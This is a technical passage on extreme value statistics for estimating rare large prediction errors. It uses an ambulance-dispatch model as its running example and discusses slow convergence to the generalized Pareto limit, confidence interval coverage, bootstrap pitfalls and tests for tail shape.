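Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 exceedances for a fit, so the last point is unusable and the one before it barely qualifies. At the other points, the intervals are so wide that almost any set of estimates looks stable. Their automated version of the procedure tended to select very low thresholds unless the shape changed a great deal. In the Padova data, the estimated shape rose until the threshold reached about 40 mm, but the intervals were so wide that the lowest candidate, 13.6 mm, looked adequate.

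The points on the plot are also not independent. The 22 errors above 24 minutes are among the 50 above 20 minutes, so one unusually large error can raise several neighbouring estimates together. A few shared errors may therefore produce a level stretch or a trend.

Belzile and Davison (2021) simulated samples of 20 to 50 values from an exact GPD and found that maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape, more so in smaller samples. It also overestimates the scale, which partly compensates, but extrapolating far beyond the data still tends to underestimate extreme events. A stability plot can therefore bend downwards at high thresholds, where few values remain, even when the GPD is exactly right, and a developer may mistake this for evidence of a bounded tail.

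The developers would need a large sample to see real drift in the shape. For Gaussian errors, the fitted shape moves by only 0.035 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The variance of the difference between two such estimates is roughly the difference between their variances, so the drift would equal 1.96 standard errors at about 240,000 calls. For lognormal errors, the fitted shape falls from 0.28 at the 80th percentile to 0.22 at the 99th, and the same calculation gives about 150,000 calls. With fewer calls, the lognormal plot would look level at about 0.25, as if the errors had a heavy tail, so a level plot does not show that the shape has reached its limit.

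### Absolute and squared errors

The pre-asymptotic shape also depends on how developers measure error. Suppose the ambulance model's signed errors were Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10.2 minutes, so that 5% of calls had an absolute error above 20 minutes. The same calls would have a squared error above 400. The two metrics rank the calls identically, so they select the same 50 in 1,000 for the fit.

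The 95th percentile of the absolute error is 1.96 standard deviations, where h is 0.428, so the pre-asymptotic shape is 1.96 × 0.428 − 1, or −0.16. Squaring the error x adds h(x)/x to the shape, which here is 0.428/1.96, or 0.22, so the shape for squared errors is +0.06. The developers would see signs of an upper bound in the absolute errors and signs of a heavy tail in the squared errors, though neither is present.

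The shapes from a maximum likelihood fit to the whole tail are closer together, at about −0.10 for absolute errors and +0.03 for squared errors, but they still have opposite signs. With 50 exceedances, under the normal approximation, the estimate would be negative in about four of five validation sets for absolute errors and about two of five for squared errors.

The table shows what these fits would predict if the developers had unlimited data but kept the 20-minute threshold. The last column uses absolute errors and sets the shape to its true limit of zero. All rates are per million calls.

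| Error above | True rate | Fit to absolute errors | Fit to squared errors | Shape fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3,280 | 3,380 | 3,250 | 3,740 |
| 40 minutes | 89 | 78 | 95 | 280 |
| 50 minutes | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 21 |

At 40 minutes, both fitted estimates are within about 12% of the true value. At 50 minutes they differ by a factor of ten, and the estimate for absolute errors is more than six times too low. Setting the shape parameter to zero gives a rate 22 times too high, because the Gaussian tail falls faster than an exponential one at these levels. More calls would remove these errors only if the developers also raised the threshold.

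Squaring the errors leaves the limiting shape ξ unchanged when ξ is zero or negative, because h(x)/x shrinks to zero in the far tail. When ξ is positive, h(x)/x approaches ξ, so squaring doubles the shape. For example, if absolute errors have ξ = 0.3, squared errors have ξ = 0.6 and therefore infinite variance.

Michelucci and Venturini fitted both absolute and squared errors in their simulated regression but showed the threshold analysis only for absolute errors, reasoning that squared errors would be analogous. This is reasonable for their data because they added uniform noise to a curve over a limited range, so the errors had a true bound and both metrics share the same negative limit. The same assumption would be poor for a model with roughly Gaussian errors.

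### How slowly the limit arrives

In 1928 Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett remarked that the distribution of the largest of a set of normal values approaches its limit "with extreme slowness". Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, showed that the largest gap between the true distribution of the maximum of n normal values and its limiting distribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, even with the best choice of centre and scale. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) reduces Hall's upper bound on this gap from 3/log n to 1/log n, but *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025) notes that no choice of centre and scale can improve the rate itself.

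Halving a quantity proportional to 1/log n requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 values to a million. *Convergence rate of extremes for the general error distribution* cites a result by Hall and Jon Wellner that the gap for exponential data shrinks like 1/n, so the same increase makes it a thousand times smaller. Both distributions have a limiting shape of zero, so one cannot tell from the limit how close a sample is to it.

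Using the pre-asymptotic shape improves the order of the error for normal maxima from 1/log n to 1/(log n)², according to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019). The measurement scale also matters, as *Higher-order expansions of powered extremes of normal samples* (2015) finds that when normal maxima are raised to a power, the rate of convergence depends on the power. Squaring helps because, by the formulas above, the pre-asymptotic shape far out in the Gaussian tail is about −1/u² for absolute errors and about 2/u⁴ for squared ones, so it approaches zero much faster on the squared scale.

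Lognormal errors converge even more slowly. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) gives the general rule, again from Smith's 1987 work, that the error of the GPD approximation with the limiting shape is of the same order as the gap between the pre-asymptotic and limiting shapes. A lognormal value is the exponential of a normal value z, and its pre-asymptotic shape is that of the normal plus h(z), which is roughly 1/z for large z. Since z grows like √(2 log n), the gap shrinks only like 1/√(log n).

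The limiting shape of a lognormal tail is zero, but its pre-asymptotic shape is 0.28 at the 95th percentile and 0.25 at the 99th. It is still 0.16 at a threshold that one value in a million exceeds, and it falls to 0.1 only at a threshold that fewer than one value in 10¹⁸ exceeds. Validation errors can plausibly be lognormal, for instance when many factors multiply to produce an error, and no realistic validation set is large enough to show that the limiting shape is zero.

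### The second-order condition

The GPD limit is sometimes called the first-order condition because it specifies the limiting shape of the tail. To study the bias at a finite threshold, theorists add a second-order condition on how the tail approaches that limit. Let A(t) be the pre-asymptotic shape minus the limiting shape at the level that one error in t exceeds. For Gaussian errors, A(20) is −0.20 and A(100) is −0.13. The condition requires A(t) eventually to keep one sign and to shrink roughly in proportion to t^ρ, where ρ is zero or negative. If ρ is −1, doubling t halves the gap. If ρ is zero, as it is for Gaussian and lognormal errors, the gap shrinks more slowly than any power of t.

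Under this condition, the bias in ξ̂ is roughly proportional to A(n/k) and the standard error to 1/√k, so their ratio depends on √k·A(n/k). If that product is close to zero, the usual interval is centred in about the right place. If it is 2 or more, the interval may miss the limiting shape most of the time.

The best k makes the bias and standard error about equal. For ρ = −1, this k grows like n^(2/3) and the error in the shape falls like n^(−1/3), so a thousandfold increase in data cuts the error by a factor of ten. For a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, ρ is −1/2, and the same increase cuts the error by a factor of about 5.6. For Gaussian errors, the best k grows only like (log n)², so going from 1,000 calls to a million would allow about four times as many exceedances and halve the error.

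The developers would need to know ρ and the size of A to use any of this, and both are harder to estimate than ξ. Belzile and Davison say that estimating ρ reliably takes unrealistically large samples, and that methods that fix ρ at a negative value tend to be more stable, even though the value may be wrong.

Another approach, used in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, adds a parameter to the GPD to describe its behaviour near the threshold, which lets developers use a lower threshold and more data. However, Belzile and Davison report that estimates of the new parameter are usually strongly correlated with those of the scale and shape, which greatly increases the uncertainty in the parameters and, to a lesser extent, in extreme levels. They are unsure whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

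### Intervals that hold for a whole class of tails

Standard theory guarantees only that, for any one tail that meets the second-order condition, a suitable interval reaches 95% coverage once n is large enough, and how large depends on the tail. Developers with 1,000 calls need an interval whose coverage at that sample size is at least 95% for every tail they consider possible. Statisticians call such an interval honest, or uniformly valid.

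In *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, Sasaki and Wang (2022) considered all heavy tails that depart from an exact Pareto by at most A·s^ρ, where s is the share of values above a given level. They take ρ as positive, so a larger ρ means faster convergence. They proved that any interval that covers the true shape uniformly over this class must have an average length of at least a constant times the worst bias that a tail in the class could cause. An interval that reflects only sampling noise is therefore too short to guarantee this coverage.

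Their remedy is to add the worst-case bias to the usual margin:

ξ̂ ± (1.96·ξ̂ + A/(1 + ρ))/√k.

The analyst must supply A and ρ. As a rule of thumb, Sasaki and Wang suggest taking ρ from the Student t distribution and choosing A so that the bias allowance is 10% of the estimated shape. With ξ̂ = 0.5 and 50 exceedances, the interval's usual half-width is 0.14 and the allowance adds 0.05. With 5,000 exceedances, the usual half-width falls to 0.014 but the allowance is still 0.05, so most of the interval's width comes from the assumed bias.

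In their simulations with 1,000 observations and ξ = 0.5, the usual 95% interval covered the true shape 91% of the time when the tail was exactly Pareto, 55% when it departed moderately from Pareto, and 61% when it departed strongly. The honest interval covered it 99%, 98% and 93% of the time in the same three cases, and was about twice as long. However, an honest interval is valid only for the class of tails the analyst assumed. With 250 observations and a strong departure, its coverage was only 87%, because the true bias could exceed the 10% allowance.

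Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, proved that no interval can adapt to the speed of convergence, staying wide when it is slow and narrowing when it is fast, over the full class of heavy tails they considered. The class of slowly converging tails includes the fast ones, and some slow tails are so close to a fast one that n observations cannot reliably tell them apart. An interval short enough for the fast tail would then miss the true value for the slow one.

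They also showed that such an interval becomes possible once the analyst rules out slow tails within a certain distance of the fast ones. This distance shrinks as n grows, and up to a factor of log n, no smaller distance would work. The excluded tails cannot be identified from the data, so the analyst must justify leaving them out on other grounds, such as knowledge of how the errors arise.

Tests based on honest intervals can miss real differences even when the assumed bias bound is right. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026), which concerns econometric methods in general, describes a "dead zone" that extends about twice the bias bound on either side of the true value. In the worst case, a test detects a difference within this zone no more often than it raises a false alarm. By analogy, a bias bound of 0.05 on the shape would, in the worst case, leave differences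 of up to 0.1 undetected, however many exceedances the developers had.

The results of Sasaki and Wang and of Carpentier and Kim apply only to heavy tails. Sasaki and Wang's margin is proportional to ξ̂, so it would be close to zero for the ambulance model, whose estimated shape is near zero. The developers could still apply the same idea by assuming a limit on how much the pre-asymptotic shape changes between 20 minutes and the error they care about. For lognormal errors, the shape falls by 0.09, from 0.28 at the 95th percentile to 0.19 at the level that one error in 10,000 exceeds. Adding 0.09 to the half-width of 0.28 for 50 exceedances gives 0.37, most of which is sampling noise. At 2,000 exceedances, the half-width from noise would be 0.04, less than the 0.09 allowed for the change in shape.

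Some guarantees assume fast convergence. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) aim for a classifier that misses far fewer than one positive case in N, where N is the number of positive training cases. They classify a case as positive if its score is below a cutoff, which they set a margin above the highest score of any known positive. To choose the margin, they fit the tail to roughly the √N highest scores, or 32 scores for 1,000 positives.

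Their proof requires the error of the GPD approximation to shrink faster than the probability of passing the threshold. They acknowledge that some distributions, such as the lognormal, violate this condition, and describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario. Gaussian scores violate it too. At a threshold that one Gaussian score in 1,000 exceeds, the distribution of exceedances differs from its limiting exponential by roughly 0.01. This is about ten times the probability of passing the threshold, and the ratio grows as the threshold rises.

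## Why a stated 95% interval often covers less than 95%

Sasaki and Wang's honest intervals allow for a tail that has not yet reached its limiting form. Coverage can also fall short when the errors above the threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) exactly, because the usual methods for computing an interval from the fit are accurate only with many exceedances. In one set of simulations with 20 exceedances, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval ranged from about 73% to about 97%, depending only on the method.

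### The symmetric interval

The simplest 95% interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p̂. It assumes that p̂ is normally distributed around the true p across validation sets and that the standard error is accurate.

For ambulance errors above 50 minutes, p̂ is 1.2 per 10,000 calls and its standard error is about 2.4, so the interval runs from −3.4 to 5.8 per 10,000, which includes impossible negative probabilities. Doing the same calculation on log p̂ removes the negative values but gives the earlier interval of 0.03 to 51 per 10,000, whose upper end conflicts with a simple count.

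The deeper problem is that the estimate and its standard error rise and fall together. Suppose three teams each have 50 exceedances averaging 5 minutes above the threshold, but their estimated shapes are −0.1, 0 and 0.2. Their symmetric intervals for the rate of errors above 50 minutes would have upper limits of about 1.6, 5.8 and 16 per 10,000. A sample that happens to lack very large errors gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval, so the interval can easily fall below the true rate. Intervals rarely fall above the true rate, because an unusually high estimate comes with a wide interval.

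Engineers often estimate the level that only one value in N exceeds, instead of the probability of exceeding a given level. The symmetric interval has the same problem there. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) warns that the interval's lower limit can fall as N grows, although the level itself can only rise.

### Profile likelihood and higher-order corrections

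A 95% profile likelihood interval contains every value of p for which the best-fitting GPD has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the overall maximum, so it needs no standard error. This cutoff is half of 3.84, the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. The method assumes that twice the drop in log-likelihood from the maximum to the true p follows this distribution, which is approximately true when k is large.

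Suppose the 50 ambulance exceedances exactly match an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes. The profile interval for the probability of an error above 50 minutes then runs from zero to about 16 per 10,000. The upper limit comes from a heavy-tailed fit with a shape of 0.33 and a scale of 4.6 minutes. The lower limit is zero because a GPD that ends at exactly 50 minutes fits almost as well as the exponential. Unlike the log-scale interval, the profile interval stays below the upper limit of 30 per 10,000 that the developers get by counting.

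Profile intervals have also performed well with block maxima. *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions* (2010) reports adequate coverage in small and moderate samples for high quantiles and for the shape of the GEV. When the true shape was within 0.01 of zero, about 95% of the intervals for the shape included zero, as expected of 95% intervals.

With few exceedances, however, the chi-squared approximation is imperfect, partly because the method treats the best-fitting σ and ξ for each candidate as if they were the true ones. Higher-order corrections address this. They start from the signed root R, which is the square root of twice the drop in log-likelihood, with a plus or minus sign for the side of the estimate on which the candidate lies. For the true value, R is approximately standard normal, with an error that shrinks like 1/√k. The corrected version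 is

R* = R + (1/R) log(Q/R),

where Q is another measure of the distance between the candidate and the estimate, which takes into account how the likelihood would respond to small changes in the data. The error of the normal approximation for R* shrinks like 1/k^(3/2). Belzile and Davison used a general formula for Q, which the statisticians Donald Fraser, Nancy Reid and colleagues had developed. For the Venezuelan rainfall records, the correction moved the 95% interval from 109–247 mm to 120–261 mm, raising both ends.

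### Coverage with 20 and 60 exceedances

In a 2021 study, Belzile and Davison tested these methods on data simulated from known distributions. Each sample had 1,800 independent values, to mimic 20 summers of daily temperatures. The task was to estimate the average size of the largest of 9,000 new values, five times as many as in the sample. In the ambulance example, this is like using 1,800 validation calls to estimate how bad the worst error in the next 9,000 is likely to be.

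The threshold-method intervals come from a GPD fitted to the largest 20, 40 or 60 values in each sample. In the cases below, the data came from a GPD with a shape of −0.1, 0 or 0.1, so the model was exactly right. Each cell gives the percentage of 95% intervals that lay entirely above the true value, then the percentage entirely below it. Both should be 2.5.

| Exceedances | True shape | Symmetric (log scale) | Profile likelihood | Higher-order |
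|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.1 | 0 / 26.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 / 26 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 3.5 / 0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0 / 27.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 3.5 / 0 |
| 60 | −0.1 | 0 / 24.5 | 1 / 5 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0 / 19 | 1.5 / 5.5 | 3 / 3 |

Even after the log transformation, the symmetric interval fell entirely below the true value about a quarter of the time and never entirely above it. With 20 exceedances, it was only 14% to 26% as wide as the profile interval. Tripling the number of exceedances helped little.

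With 60 exceedances, the profile interval missed the true value 6% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%, but most of those misses understated the worst error. As a result, the upper limit was too low 5% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. This is probably because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape parameter in small samples, which pulls the whole interval down. With 20 exceedances, the profile interval covered the true value 97% to 98.5% of the time, so it was, if anything, wider than necessary.

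The results were almost the same for the level that one value in 9,000 exceeds. For profile intervals, these results also apply to probabilities, because checking whether the data are compatible with "one error in 9,000 exceeds 50 minutes" is the same test whether the unknown is the 50 minutes or the one in 9,000.

With 60 exceedances, the higher-order interval was the best balanced and about 1.25 times as wide as the profile interval. It was 1.75 to 2 times as wide with 20 exceedances, and too cautious at the upper end. Belzile and Davison recommend it for samples of more than about 50 exceedances, roughly the number the ambulance developers have, and advise against ever using symmetric intervals for these quantities. For block maxima, they found that profile intervals did well and that the corrections added little.

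Coverage was worse when the data did not come from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). For a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and 60 exceedances, the profile interval fell entirely below the true value 7.5% of the time, three times the intended 2.5%. The higher-order interval did so 4% of the time. This additional error comes from fitting a GPD to a tail that does not exactly follow one, so no correction to the likelihood can remove it.

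### The bootstrap

The developers can also replace the mathematical approximation with simulation. In a parametric bootstrap, they draw 50 artificial exceedances from their fitted GPD, fit a new GPD to them and calculate p. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

A percentile interval computed from artificial samples assumes that the fitted GPD is close enough to the true tail for the artificial estimates to vary as much as real ones. It also repeats any bias in the estimator. If maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape, ξ̂ is probably too low, and the artificial samples will give shapes that are lower still. The percentiles are then too low by about twice the bias, unless the developers correct for it.

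A more careful version uses simulation only to replace the chi-squared cutoff. For each candidate value, the developers simulate from the GPD that fits best among those with that value, and count how often the drop in log-likelihood is at least as large as the one they observed. Belzile and Davison used this method on the upper limit of human lifespan, with Italian records of people who lived past 105. At thresholds of 107 and 108 years, which leave 946 and 415 lifetimes, the simulated p-values agreed with the chi-squared ones. They left the method out of their main simulations because of the computation it requires, so they do not report its coverage with 20 or 60 exceedances.

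In its simplest form, the ordinary bootstrap resamples the observed errors without fitting a distribution to them. This works well for averages of well-behaved data, but a resample can never contain an error larger than the largest in the original sample. None of the 1,000 ambulance errors exceeded an hour, so no resample will contain one that does, and both ends of the bootstrap interval for the probability of such an error are zero.

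If the developers estimate p by counting and have 1/p calls, they can expect one error above x. There is about a 37% chance that they see none, in which case the interval is again zero to zero, which excludes p. Its coverage therefore cannot be higher than about 63%. By the 3/n rule, they would need 3/p calls to reduce the chance of seeing no such errors to 5%.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, found that the problem can persist even with well over 1/p observations. They estimated the chance that a sum of independent values exceeds a high level, treating the observed values as the whole distribution. If the values have light tails, a large sum usually comes from many moderately large values, and even a small sample contains plenty of those. If the tails are heavy, the sum usually passes the level because of one very large value,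 so the task is much like estimating the probability of a single large model error.

One simulation study used a true probability p of about one in 100,000 and repeated the experiment 100 times for each sample size. For Gaussian data, the bootstrap intervals covered p more than 90% of the time with as few as 100 values, although at that sample size they were about 10,000 times as wide as p. For a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose shape parameter is 0.25, coverage fell far short of 95% for every sample size below ten million, including one million, which is ten times 1/p.

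A limiting shape of zero did not guarantee accurate estimates either. With 100,000 values, Huang and colleagues got worse estimates from lognormal data than from a Student t with five degrees of freedom, although the t distribution's tail is eventually much heavier. This fits the lognormal's slow convergence, since its pre-asymptotic shape is still around 0.25 at any realistic threshold.

The natural remedy is to fit a GPD to the tail of each resample, as Litvinova and Silvapulle did with the fire insurance claims. Huang and colleagues tried this on the same t distribution with a true probability of about 6 in 100 million. Coverage usually improved and often came close to the target. But when they fitted the GPD to the top 5% of a million values, none of their 30 intervals contained the true probability. The intervals' average width was only an eighth of that probability. More data had reduced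 the random error but not the bias of the GPD at that threshold, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Heavy tails also make intervals for simple averages of a model's errors unreliable. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) fitted a Student t distribution to the errors in each of nine test sets, which contained between 2,040 and 13,885 machine learning predictions of chemical and physical properties. For six of the nine, the best fit had fewer than three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a tail shape parameter above 1/3.

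Pernot then simulated 1,000 datasets of 5,000 predictions in which the models stated their own uncertainty correctly. For each dataset he divided every error by its stated uncertainty, averaged the squares and calculated a 95% bootstrap interval corrected for bias and skewness. The true average was one. When the scaled errors had light tails, about 95% of the intervals included one. Coverage began to fall when the scaled errors followed a t distribution with fewer than six degrees of freedom, and reached 65% at 2.1 degrees of freedom. The average in that case depends heavily on rare huge errors, so a sample without them gives a low average and a narrow interval, as with the symmetric interval for p.

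The resampling method also matters for block maxima. Some analysts use sliding blocks, overlapping windows that move along the data one value at a time, because they use the data better than separate blocks do. Bücher and Staud (2024), in *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method*, prove that the standard ways of bootstrapping sliding-block maxima give the wrong spread however large the sample, even when the underlying values are independent. Resampling the maxima of separate blocks does work, and the paper offers a modified scheme for sliding blocks. Gilleland's review for atmospheric scientists, *Bootstrap methods for statistical inference. Part ii*, also discusses how hard it is to find an accurate bootstrap for extremes.

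### Errors with a hard upper limit

All the likelihood-based methods so far need ξ to be above −1/2. River levels and wind speeds rarely violate this, but some measures of model error can. Suppose developers score a classifier by one minus the probability it gave to the correct answer, so errors lie between 0 and 1. If errors close to 1 are about as common as errors of 0.95, the tail near the limit resembles a uniform distribution and ξ is −1. If the classifier is overconfident, its mistakes cluster near 1 and ξ is below −1. In general, when the chance of an error within a distance d of the limit is proportional to d^a, ξ is −1/a.

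The usual theory gets the standard error from the variance of the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood. This variance is infinite when ξ is −1/2 or lower. A small change in the fitted endpoint then greatly changes the likelihood of any observation close to it, so a few of the largest errors determine the fit and the estimates are no longer approximately normal. The formula for the variance of ξ̂, (1 + ξ)²/k, no longer applies, and at ξ = −1 it gives an interval of zero width.

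A different interval can still be informative in this situation. Suppose that 50 exceedances are uniformly distributed between the threshold and an unknown endpoint. The endpoint cannot be below the largest exceedance. With 95% confidence, it is also no more than about 6% further from the threshold than that exceedance, since 0.05^(−1/50) is 1.06. This interval lies entirely above the largest observed error and is much shorter than normal theory usually allows with 50 observations.

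When the shape parameter is below −1, the likelihood has no maximum, but software may still return an estimate because the numerical search has to stop somewhere. Belzile and Davison avoided this in their simulations by keeping the GEV shape at or above −1.

Erofeev, Nadiga and Timofeyev (2026) encountered this problem in *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems*. An echo-state network is a recurrent neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. They trained one on a chaotic model of four competing species and tested whether it reproduced both the typical behaviour and the extremes of the populations. They generated ten million points each from the equations and the network, took the maximum of each block of 50, 100 or 200 points, and fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the maxima.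 The estimated shape parameters ranged from −0.83 to −1.11.

The intervals came from a parametric bootstrap with 2,000 artificial datasets for each fit. They were very narrow because each dataset had at least 50,000 maxima. For one species and blocks of 100 points, the interval for the shape parameter was −1.14 to −1.09 for the equations and −1.09 to −1.06 for the network, with a small gap between the two before rounding. If the intervals were reliable, that gap would be evidence that the network's tail differs slightly from the real one.

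Erofeev and colleagues caution that the theory is irregular for shape parameters this low, that their intervals may not have 95% coverage, and that readers should interpret the estimates carefully. Each bootstrap repetition runs the same numerical search on data drawn from a fitted GEV, so the bootstrap measures how much the search's output varies, even where the likelihood has no maximum. The bootstrap maxima are also independent, while successive maxima from a simulated time series may not be. Erofeev and colleagues base their main conclusion, that the network reproduces the extremes well, on histograms of the block maxima, which match closely.

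### Small-sample remedies

With few exceedances, the data are consistent with a wide range of tail shapes. Methods that give steadier estimates do so by adding an assumption about which shapes are plausible.

**Probability-weighted moments** add the mildest one, that the average error is finite. The method uses the average excess over the threshold, a₀, and a second average, a₁, in which each excess carries a weight equal to the share of exceedances larger than it. It then solves for the two parameters:

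ξ̂ = 2 − a₀/(a₀ − 2a₁),

σ̂ = 2a₀a₁/(a₀ − 2a₁).

For exponential errors with a mean of 5 minutes, a₀ is 5 and a₁ is 1.25, which gives a shape of 0 and a scale of 5. The estimated shape is always below 1, so the fitted tail always has a finite mean. In large samples the method is less efficient than maximum likelihood, and the variance of ξ̂ is a third larger when the true shape is zero. The method can also give an endpoint below the largest observed error.

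Huang and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with probability-weighted moments in their bootstrap experiment. With the top 1% of 10,000 values, or 100 exceedances, the two methods had similar coverage, but the average interval was about 190 times as wide as the true probability with probability-weighted moments and nearly 600 times with maximum likelihood. With the top 0.5% of a million values, or 5,000 exceedances, the maximum likelihood intervals were about a sixth narrower. A third method, matching the ordinary mean and variance of the exceedances, had lower coverage than either in most settings. The paper notes that this method is known to be unreliable for shape parameters above 0.2, and the shape parameter here was 0.25. Each setting was repeated only 30 times, so a difference in coverage of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

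**Penalised likelihood** rules out very heavy tails more firmly. A version Stuart Coles and Mark Dixon proposed in 1999 subtracts ξ/(1 − ξ) from the log-likelihood when the shape ξ is between 0 and 1. It does not penalise negative shapes, and it rules out shapes of 1 or more. The penalty would move an estimate of 0.2 to about 0.16 with 50 exceedances, and an estimate of 0.5 to near 0.2 with ten.

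Coles and Dixon designed the penalty for block maxima, where maximum likelihood occasionally gives implausibly heavy tails in small samples. For threshold exceedances, maximum likelihood already tends to underestimate the shape parameter, and the penalty lowers every positive estimate further. This makes the estimates less erratic, but it also makes underestimates of rare large errors more common.

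With **a Bayesian prior**, the developers state which shapes they consider plausible before they see the data, then combine this with the likelihood. In 2000, Eduardo Martins and Jery Stedinger proposed a widely used prior for floods, which allows shapes between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. It is about as precise as an estimate from 67 exceedances, which is more than the ambulance developers have. Combined with their estimate of 0 ± 0.28, it would give roughly 0.06 ± 0.18.

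The narrower interval's coverage depends on how well the prior matches the true shape. In a rough calculation with normal approximations and 50 exceedances, the interval would contain the true shape more than 99% of the time if that shape were 0.1 and about 98% of the time if it were 0. If it were −0.2, coverage would be only about 57%, because the prior would pull the estimate towards positive values. Martins and Stedinger could draw on long experience with rivers. Developers of a new model have no comparable record, though the errors of earlier models on similar tasks might provide one.

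A Bayesian analysis can be useful even without an informative prior, because it gives a single probability that includes the uncertainty about the shape. The ambulance developers' best-fitting tail, with a shape of zero, gives a chance of 1 in 60,000 that an error exceeds an hour. If they instead average this chance over all the shapes consistent with their 50 exceedances, weighting each by its plausibility and adjusting the scale to match, they get about 1 in 17,000. The average is more than three times higher because the heavier tails raise the probability far more than the lighter ones lower it.

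## Bounded or heavy-tailed: what an uncertain sign does to the conclusion

The Bayesian average combines tails that call for very different decisions. The ambulance developers' data are consistent with shapes of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. With a shape of −0.2, no error can exceed 50 minutes. With a shape of 0, an error above two hours happens about once in 10 billion calls, or effectively never. With a shape of 0.2, it happens about once in 156,000 calls, so a service that takes 1,000 calls a day would average one every five months.

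The sign also determines how much protection a safety allowance gives. Suppose dispatchers add minutes to each predicted time to make overruns ten times rarer. If the tail is bounded, they never need to add more than 50 minutes. If it is exponential, each tenfold reduction takes another 11.5 minutes. If the shape is 0.2, each tenfold reduction multiplies the allowance by about 1.6, so 50 minutes becomes 79, then 125.

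### Testing for a shape of zero

The standard test rejects an exponential tail (ξ = 0) if ξ̂ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which with 50 exceedances means below −0.28 or above 0.28. When the tail is exponential, the test rejects it 5% of the time. Its power is the probability that it rejects when the true shape is not zero.

The standard error of ξ̂ is 1/√k when the shape is zero and (1 + ξ)/√k otherwise, so the test reaches 80% power when

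k = ((1.96 + 0.84(1 + ξ))/|ξ|)².

For a shape of −0.1 this gives (2.72/0.1)², or about 740 exceedances, and for 0.1 it gives (2.89/0.1)², or about 830. The table assumes, as before, that 5% of errors pass the threshold.

| True shape | Power with 50 exceedances | Exceedances for 80% power | Calls for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 25% | 170 | 3,500 |
| −0.1 | 8% | 740 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 3,200 | 65,000 |
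| 0.1 | 14% | 830 | 17,000 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 220 | 4,400 |

With 1,000 calls, the developers would fail to detect a tail shape of 0.2 two times out of three. They would reject an exponential tail barely more often with a shape of −0.1 than with a shape of zero.

Simulations in *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart, 2011) agree with these figures. They used 10,000 samples for each of many shapes and sample sizes, and a test based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the excesses divided by their mean. For a GPD with ξ below 1/2, this equals 1/√(1 − 2ξ), so it is 1 for an exponential tail, smaller for a bounded one and larger for a heavy one. At a shape of 0.1, the test had a power of 14% with 50 values, 58% with 500 and 85% with 1,000, which fits the estimate of 830 values for 80% power.

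In the same simulations, 95% of samples of 50 values from an exponential distribution had a coefficient of variation between 0.76 and 1.26. Those limits are the exact values for GPDs with shapes of about −0.36 and 0.18, so the developers could accept a sample as exponential even if its coefficient of variation matched that of a bounded or heavy-tailed GPD in that range.

Other tests still need data. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) proposes a test based on an estimate of the largest possible value, but reports that Greenwood's test, which is equivalent to the coefficient of variation, has more power to detect heavy tails.

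### A test that finds nothing

Tests on small samples rarely reject any hypothesis, so failing to reject a shape of zero is weak evidence that the shape is zero. Del Castillo and colleagues note that when the sample is small enough, the test always accepts an exponential tail. Their example uses daily changes in the dollar-yen exchange rate from 1979 to 2003. For the 2,000 largest falls in the dollar, a test that combines eight thresholds rejected an exponential tail (p = 0.002), and a GPD fit gave a shape of 0.07. A single test on only the highest values would have accepted an exponential tail.

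A GEV fitted to the largest fall in each year gave a shape of about 0.18, but the interval included both distributions with an upper limit and distributions with an infinite mean. Twenty-five annual maxima were therefore too few to establish the sign of the shape, although 2,000 exceedances from the same series could.

To support an exponential tail, developers would have to show that the whole interval for ξ lies close to zero. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. If the true shape is zero, k must be about (3.24/0.1)², or 1,050, for a 95% interval to fall within ±0.1 in 80% of validation sets. That takes 21,000 calls.

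Even this would not determine how often errors exceed an hour. With the average excess fixed at 5 minutes, errors exceed an hour in 1 call in 12,000 if the shape is 0.1, and in 1 call in 9 million if it is −0.1.

A rejection can mislead too, because the test measures the shape at the threshold the data allow. The absolute value of a Student t variable with ten degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, with a limiting shape of 0.1, but its coefficient of variation is only 0.82 because the bulk of the distribution is nearly Gaussian. In the simulations of del Castillo and colleagues, which used every value rather than just the tail, the test rejected an exponential in 99% of samples of 500, wrongly pointing towards a bounded tail.

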